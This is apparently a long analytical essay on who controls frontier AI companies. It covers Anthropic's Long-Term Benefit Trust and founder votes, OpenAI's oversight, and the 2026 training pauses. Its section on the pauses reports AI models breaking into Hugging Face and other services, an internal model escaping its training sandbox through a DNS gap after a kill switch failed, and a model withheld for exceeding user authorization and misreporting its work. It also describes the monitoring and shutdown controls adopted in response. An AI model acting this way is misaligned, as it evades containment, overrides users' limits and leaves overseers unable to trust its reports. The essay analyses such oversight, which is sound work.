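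Large shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's public purpose, but ordinary investors have little reason to sue if they expect it to lower their returns. The Foundation owns more than enough shares to sue and has a duty to the mission, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board it would be suing.

That leaves the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers. They have the legal authority, and the agreements give them more information than the public gets. But their motives are mixed. California's agreement refers to OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its economic benefit of more than $1 billion a year, and its first condition is that the company keep its headquarters in the state. Bonta's office is therefore overseeing a company that the state wants to keep. This is a milder form of the conflict that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission.

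An attorney general would also have to act quickly. Musk filed his federal case in 2024, but the verdict came in May 2026, after OpenAI had finished restructuring. A judge can order a company to delay a disputed action while a case continues, but only if someone requests the order in time. The 21-day notice gives the attorneys general time to do so before changes to the Foundation's control. They get no such notice before a dangerous model release and would probably have to rely on the SSC to halt it.

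## Anthropic's trust and founder votes, compared with companies that have no such trust

Attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's mission because a charity controls the company. Anthropic is not controlled by a charity. Its main institutional check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which Anthropic designed itself and whose trustees can choose most of its directors. But when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

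### The design of 2023

Anthropic argued in 2023 that public benefit corporation status lets directors serve the public but doesn't make them accountable to it, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. It therefore added a class of stock to its charter, Class T, which only the trust would hold and which has no claim on profits. The stock gave the trust the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The number it could elect would grow with time and with the money the company raised, and would reach a majority within four years.

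Anthropic wanted to phase in this right so it could correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought young companies work better with fewer people to consult. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than intervene in daily business, for example by making sure executives had good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

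The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them, so it matters a great deal whom the founding document allows to enforce the trust.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps the founders from picking later trustees directly, but a trustee who often disagrees with the others could be replaced within a year. Weinberg, a reporter who covers AI and business, wrote in 2026 that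 trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares.

Under the 2023 design, the trustees can agree on amendments to the trust with the board or with the other shareholders. "Failsafe" provisions also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the percentages. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to other companies.

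### How the trust gained and lost its majority

Under a schedule made public in 2024, the trust was due to gain the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors that November. Filling those seats took much longer. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined in early 2026. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust had chosen four of the directors.

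That majority lasted less than six weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found in October that the seat was still empty. The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders: chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

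For more than four months, the trust controlled a majority of the seats but not of the votes. If the board had split evenly over a model release, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter. Only the trustees could fill the empty seat, so the founders did not cause this. Suitable candidates may be hard to find because Anthropic does business or competes with so many companies. loops suspected that Kreps had left over a conflict of interest.

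The trust has also had vacancies. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, only Shah remained of the original five trustees, and one of the five seats was empty. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's arrival days before the filing.

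### The founders' share

According to Anthropic (2026), the company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $94 billion in total. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before such a sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
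| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

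General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' share has (0.501/0.499)*A* votes, or about 1.004*A*, where *A* is the total number of Class A votes. Its votes therefore increase in proportion whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Those shares were worth about $20 billion per founder at the offering price. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company, which brings their share of the general votes to about 55 percent or more.

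Lichtenberg reports that the founders can give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how the Founder LLC votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2 percent of Anthropic and still control 50.1 percent of the general votes. This lets them honor their pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity without losing power. They could also one day control a company in which they had almost no money at stake.

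The Founder LLC votes as a majority of its members decides. Its seven members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them therefore control the share. If only three remained, two would be enough. Dario Amodei can't use the share alone, which differs from companies with a single controlling founder. But the seven have worked together for years, and two are siblings.

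If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders in effect decide. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes are in favor of a proposal, 60 percent of the founders' votes are counted in favor too. The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three founders have been in the LLC for 90 days.

The trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share is gone, the board would split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Outside investors would then need at least two elections to replace most of a seven-person board, even if the trust no longer existed.

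### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a powerful new model next month. The three directors elected by the founders agree with them, but the trustees think the model is too dangerous.

The trustees would first have to hear about the plan. They probably would, since Weinberg reported that they often attend board meetings and give advice on safety. Their legal right to advance notice covers only events that could significantly alter the company, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of Anthropic's shares. Selling access to a model that stays on Anthropic's own servers might not count.

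The trustees could not halt the release themselves, because Anthropic's filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade all four of the directors they elected to vote against it in order to defeat the other three. If each of the four had an independent 0.9 probability of voting against it, the chance that all four would is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If one of the four seats were empty, the best possible result would be a tie.

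If one of the four sided with the executives, the trustees could remove that director and elect another. They would need a candidate willing to join the board during a dispute and able to understand the evidence within weeks. They took more than four months to begin replacing Kreps, and may not have replaced him yet, so they might well miss the deadline.

The founders might then turn to the employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. These reportedly include the trust's choice of directors, which the board's nominating committee can refer to an employee vote in certain cases. If so, it matters a great deal who sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require the committee to be independent, but they exempt companies in which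 one party controls the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualified because the trust can elect a majority of the board, and that it used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Many employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, so they might support the trustees. But they would be voting on a dispute that involves their own bosses, and those who own shares could lose money if the company canceled a profitable release.

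The founders' 50.1 percent would be of limited use in this dispute. It lets them replace the three directors who already agree with them, but not the trust's four. They also could not amend the charter alone, because Delaware law requires the board to approve an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's four directors could refuse. Those directors could not amend it without the founders' votes either. The resulting stalemate favors the trustees as long as their directors stay united.

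The failsafe would let other shareholders override the trust without its consent. loops found no such power in the pre-offering charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement, if it exists. One reported threshold is 85 percent of shareholders' votes. If that figure is right and the founders' 50.1 percent counts toward it, nobody can remove the trust without the founders, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, including their own. If only Class A votes count, anyone with more than 15 percent of them could block removal, and the founders' own Class A shares would give them most of what they need.

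An 85 percent rule would therefore protect the trust well against investors acting alone, but less well against investors and founders acting together. The two groups would be most likely to unite if the trustees stopped a very profitable release, which is the kind of decision the trust exists to make.

In a dispute, Anthropic's board and founders would both have leverage beyond formal votes. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei for defying it, staff could threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Amazon and Google have no votes, but Anthropic depends on them for much of its computing power. The trust's agreement can't prevent either company from backing the founders, just as OpenAI's charter couldn't prevent Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

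### What critics and defenders say

Critics object first to secrecy. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and noted that it had not disclosed its terms. loops wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed. The voting agreement could in principle require the trustees to appoint particular people. loops had no evidence that it did, but outsiders can't rule this out without reading the agreement. Anthropic has asked the public to rely on the trust, so it should have published these terms when it announced the trust in 2023.

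Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him on the second point. The original five included Christiano, who ran an AI safety research group, but the four in office in October 2026 are experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, not AI safety. KSL names Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and neither is an AI safety specialist.

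Trustees can ask hard questions without being researchers. Bernanke has supervised banks that understood their own risks better than he did, and Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But trustees from outside the field depend more on what the company's staff tell them, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have formal authority but leave more of the real authority with the executives.

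The defenders' best argument is that the structure protects safety decisions from investors. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that their votes would generally not change any result. At OpenAI in 2023, investors and employees with shares to sell helped overturn the board's decision. Anthropic's public shareholders can still sell their stock, which would lower its price, but they can't vote to replace directors who put safety ahead of profit. Defenders also point to the trust's right to advance notice, which gives its directors a chance to object before a major change to the company.

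However, insulation from investors protects the founders as well as the mission. Before the offering, investors elected the director in Razavi's seat. Now the Founder LLC chooses all three directors whom the trust does not. Investors may have been a poor check on safety, because they usually profit from speed, but they could have opposed a founder who was running the company badly. Vonk (2026) wrote in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic had deliberately switched off shareholder oversight, leaving only oversight by governments. This leaves out the trust, but the founders did gain freedom from shareholder oversight.

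Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has the opposite worry about people who guard a company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let an independent board keep control of the brand's social mission. Ben & Jerry's later said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the guardians could do whatever they wanted, however much they hurt Unilever, and that "they couldn't easily be removed."

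Under Anthropic's failsafe, trustees who behaved absurdly would eventually face removal, but so could trustees who are right and unpopular. A high voting threshold helps protect unpopular trustees because it requires agreement among people with different interests. Making removal slow as well would help more, because shareholders could not then act in the heat of a dispute over one release.

### How the trust meets the five conditions

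The trust's greatest strength is its independence. Three of its four trustees in October 2026 had joined after the board chose the original trustees, and no trustee can own a stake in Anthropic. If the published rule for choosing trustees is complete, other trustees chose those three. Trustees probably still learn about candidates from people who know the founders, but this is a much weaker tie than appointment by a chief executive.

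Whether the trustees get enough information is harder to judge. They attend meetings, but they are part-time, and critics have urged them to hire full-time staff whom Anthropic can't dismiss. Such staff could read test results before executives summarized them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, closes with a commentary from the trustees, which gives them a regular chance to speak in public. But the company publishes the report, and a yearly comment would come too late to affect most releases.

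The trust's authority is large but indirect. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove its directors, who will make up most of the board's *authorized* members. An empty seat counts as authorized but has no vote, so these directors may not hold most of the votes. Under the attorneys general's conditions, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees must get four other people to do so. But Anthropic's trustees can replace the company's directors, a power OpenAI's committee lacks.

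The trustees hold no stock in the company and their pay does not depend on sales, so they have no financial motive to approve a dangerous release. But nobody rewards them for confronting the company's leaders either. As far as is publicly known, they have never removed a director or forced the founders to change course. They may not have needed to, or they may have been unwilling.

Durability is the most doubtful of the five. Most of the trust's first members have already left, and on paper the trust will outlast the founders' control. Anthropic also planned for the Class T share passing to someone not bound by the trust's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on public benefit. But no one has yet tested whether a trust decision would hold against opposition from the founders, the employees, and investors who had just paid $94 billion for stock.

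Some critics have suggested that Dario Amodei could make an attempt to remove him more likely to succeed by telling his staff now that he would not maneuver against the board or the trustees, and that employees should not do so for him. This personal commitment would supplement the institutional check where it is weakest.

### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders wanted something like Anthropic's trust but did not get it. After Google bought the laboratory in 2014, they asked for years for a separate legal structure, similar to those that nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google already owned the laboratory and had little reason to give up control of it, and it ended the talks in 2021.

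Anthropic, by contrast, wrote an early version of its trust into its first investment documents in 2021, when investors could still accept the structure or decline to invest. A founder who waits until the company is valuable to create such a trust needs the consent of people who have already paid for control. Yudkowsky similarly advises adopting personal rules before the temptation arises.

Technology founders often keep control for themselves. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Weinberg reported that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta, which builds the Muse models, with less than 15 percent of the shares. Meta's board could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect a new board that would reappoint him. Meta has no separate body that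 chooses directors in the public interest.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. The company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and gave him supervoting shares before its own public offering that June. Dropping benefit status changed little about who controlled xAI, because the status had not taken any power from Musk, but it removed a legal duty to weigh the public's interests. It also shows how easily a founder can cancel a promise when no one else has to consent.

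| Company | Who can legally dismiss the leader | Who chooses those people | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | The LTBT chooses four of seven directors, the Founder LLC three | A split or vacancy among the trust's four, an employee vote in some cases, or a staff revolt |
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and staff could threaten to leave again |
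| Google DeepMind | The management of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's board, which its two founders can largely choose with about half the votes | Little, but Alphabet would be judging by its own interests |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| xAI | The board of SpaceX | Mainly Musk, through supervoting shares | Musk can probably replace the directors |

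The head of Google DeepMind is the easiest of these leaders to dismiss, because he is an employee of a larger company. That does little to protect the public, since Alphabet is competing with the other AI companies and could remove him for being too cautious as easily as for being reckless. A check on power over AI needs people who can dismiss a leader and have a reason to care about more than the company's success.

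On that test, Anthropic and OpenAI have better structures than the other three. Anthropic differs from Meta because of the one Class T share. Without it, the founders' share would let a majority of seven people elect the entire board, and Anthropic's public shareholders would have no more say than Meta's. Anthropic's claim to be governed differently therefore depends almost entirely on the trust's four seats, so leaving one of them empty for months is hard to excuse.

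## Pledges and pauses that leaders imposed on themselves

Most of the restraint outsiders have seen at frontier AI companies has come from their leaders rather than their oversight bodies, first as written promises and then, in 2026, as a series of pauses and delays. Anthropic's trustees have never publicly overruled its executives, and Kolter has described only two formal requests by OpenAI's safety committee for a delay.

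### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. Its founders feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

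To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to give up the race just when winning seemed possible. It could easily avoid doing so, because it decides whether a rival is close, careful and well-intentioned. Leaders tend to think badly of their rivals, as OpenAI's founders did of DeepMind's head in 2017. The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's mission, but they would struggle to prove in court that a rival fitted such a vague description.

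OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, so the promise is untested and the company has given up nothing to keep it. The company came closest to a merger of this kind in its brief talks with Anthropic after Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. The company committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for a model's level of danger. Only the board could change the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it.

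The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model needed them. But earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept its existing safeguards and continued testing models for dangerous abilities. It promised public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a safety roadmap whose goals it described as targets rather than hard commitments. Many of the stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development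 if its leaders both considered it the front-runner in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that a company acting alone could not achieve some of the safeguards its old policy would have required for later models, such as security against the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

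These are serious arguments, and they rest partly on things Anthropic had learned since 2023. But the promise was supposed to withstand competition, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. By February 2026 the company was also finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the next danger thresholds, so the old rule might soon have become hard to keep. Schelling's point about promises that people make to themselves applies here. Nobody else had the right to hold Anthropic to its word, so it could release itself. The board and the trust had a chance to object, but neither has done so publicly.

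The new condition is much weaker. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both parts of it are met, and if they think a rival is ahead, they have no duty to delay, however dangerous their own model is.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2024 policy already included an exception for competition. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

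OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

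These clauses are more honest than a promise that a company would quietly abandon under pressure, but several companies can use the same argument. Suppose a reckless company adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and two careful ones add 1 point each, for a total of about 12. If the first careful company relaxes and now adds 3 points, it can say it raised the total only from 12 to 14. If the second does the same, it can say it raised the total only from 14 to 16. Each increase is small compared with the reckless company's 10 points, but together they make the total a third larger.

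Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it has used its clause. As far as outsiders know, the clauses are also untested.

### The founders' giving pledge

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, nearly all of which is in Anthropic shares. Each of the seven held about $20 billion in shares at the offering price, so together they would give away about $112 billion and keep about $4 billion each. Amodei named no deadline, and no public document gives anyone the right to enforce the pledge. The shares began trading only in November, so it is too early to judge whether the founders will keep the pledge.

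If they do, the gift will be a real financial sacrifice, but they will keep control, because their combined share of general votes would fall from about 55 percent to about 51.

The pledge may also do little to reduce the temptation to put growth first. A 10 percent rise in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to what each founder can give away. A founder who expects that money to cure diseases could sincerely conclude that a profitable release helps the world both through the product and through the donations it funds. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same temptation.

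### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI adopted the first of the 2026 restraints after the July attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reported, four other services. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause had lasted two weeks, and some of the work had already resumed. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones.

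OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. It had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, which called for stronger safeguards at that level. This written rule probably contributed to the pause, but OpenAI could change it, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting it.

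刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The system was supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect only later ones. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and described the safeguards it was preparing for the model's release. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on sale within days.

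OpenAI paused training again on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model had got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its DNS filtering, which limits the internet addresses a computer can look up. The kill switch meant to stop the model failed. This pause covered the company's most capable models and lasted until 1 October.

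While it was in force, OpenAI proposed a stricter practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and did not claim that its own documents were good enough yet.

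OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turned some of these emergency measures into standing rules for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the main rules. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When staff order a halt to a research job, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

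The automatic stop is the closest example here to the shutdown Yudkowsky imagined, because it takes effect before anyone can argue for an exception. But it mostly binds the models and the engineers who run them. OpenAI's leaders still decide what to train and can change the system.

### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company was concerned that the model might exceed what users had authorized or misreport what it had done. Such faults would be serious in a model that can act on people's files and accounts.

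Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but differed on how much credit OpenAI deserved. Fazl Barez of Oxford University thought it great news that a company would stop a release over failed tests, but did not want such choices to depend on a voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

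Baronchelli's comparison is fair, but carmakers have sold dangerous cars, and Boeing kept the 737 MAX in service after the first crash, whereas OpenAI acted before any customer had used the new model. OpenAI probably sacrificed less than the word "halted" implies, because it kept selling GPT-6 Astra and gave up only an upgrade. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision too.

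### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also paused some of its training in the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw both companies' pauses as a direct result of an open letter that Amodei signed. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development if necessary.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Slowing down would require coordination between companies and then between governments. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company would not slow down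 on its own. He also noted the company's warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI.

Anthropic then went further. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation and described steps the company was taking without waiting for others. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to the passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company moved the date from November to January mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

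*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused some model launches and promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment, so Anthropic can end it without breaking its word.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much difference these steps would make. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates as medians with wide uncertainty.

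| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

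The six-week delay slows Anthropic so little because its other research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the effect is slightly too low. Delays after every AI model would add up, but only if Anthropic kept them up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

These figures measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. A six-week delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses the time to protect its next model from theft. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which may set it back more than the delay.

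Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but the company could easily absorb the financial loss. Mowshowitz reported that it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and $131 billion in cash before the public offering. If the delay hypothetically cost 5 percent of a quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $840 million, or less than 1 percent of that cash.

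### Who decided

The companies' public accounts give executives the leading role, although boards or trustees may have taken part in private.

| Restraint | Who announced it | Incident beforehand | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI and Altman | Attack on Hugging Face | Smaller training runs and preparations to release Astra |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Model's escape on 20 September | Sales of existing models |
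| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | September's escape, though not the stated reason | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Amodei | None, according to Amodei | Research on future models |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei | None, according to Amodei | Other uses of each new model |

In his passage on the delay, Amodei attributes it to "we" and does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but OpenAI presented withholding GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own choice. The committee could have requested it, or executives could have acted first because they expected such a request.

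It matters who ordered a pause, because the same people can usually end it. Executives would have needed to satisfy the SSC before restarting OpenAI's largest training run if the committee had ordered it to stop. If executives stopped the run themselves, they also judge when they have enough evidence of alignment to continue, while facing questions from investors about growth.

Later promises leave similar room for judgment. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard "when proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both promises depend on the judgment of people who have strong reasons not to conclude that they should stop.

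### Sacrifice or convenience

Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that leaders can restrain themselves. OpenAI paused training over security problems that its executives could have fixed without stopping any training, and it did so while its losses were growing. According to 刘, its second-quarter revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic. Anthropic delayed a major training run when, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong and no law required the delay.

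The more skeptical reading is that leaders pause when they have little to lose, when an incident leaves them little choice, or when it suits them for other reasons. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape by its own models, and the August pause did not affect its next release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman told a staff meeting in September about a possible joint pause with rivals, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Some of the outsiders 刘 described suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for training runs that were going badly.

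Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. OpenAI announced its August pause two weeks after it began, when part of the work had resumed. Anthropic announced its delay in the month the run was due to start. Neither company had published its training schedule, so outsiders have to trust the executives about what would otherwise have happened.

Fortune described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Amodei would accept part of this description, since his "race to the top" theory is that responsible practices help a company recruit staff and win customers, which pushes its rivals to copy them. A pause that improves a company's reputation can therefore be self-interested and still useful. But this incentive works only while the company gains more in reputation than it loses by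 stopping. It will be weakest when a company has to choose between safety and staying among the leading developers.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes does not, which seems true of both companies. Their leaders have accepted delays of weeks, but none is known to have made a sacrifice that would give a competitor the lead. Anthropic withdrew the one promise that might have required it to make such a sacrifice.

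Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for the hopeful reading, because no incident forced it. But it also shows how far the company has moved from self-binding. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, while the 2026 delay was left to its leaders, who were free to decide whether to wait and for how long.

### The competitive objection

Leaders who reject stronger promises usually argue that if one company holds back, someone worse will take the lead. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company that falls behind also loses revenue, researchers and influence over how others behave. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody followed, its customers would move to rivals and the risk from those rivals would remain.

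This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company, but not to the measures that companies have actually taken. If a six-week delay changes the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it is very unlikely to decide a race with China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China's progress, such as controls on the chips it can buy, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

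Lifland takes the objection more seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

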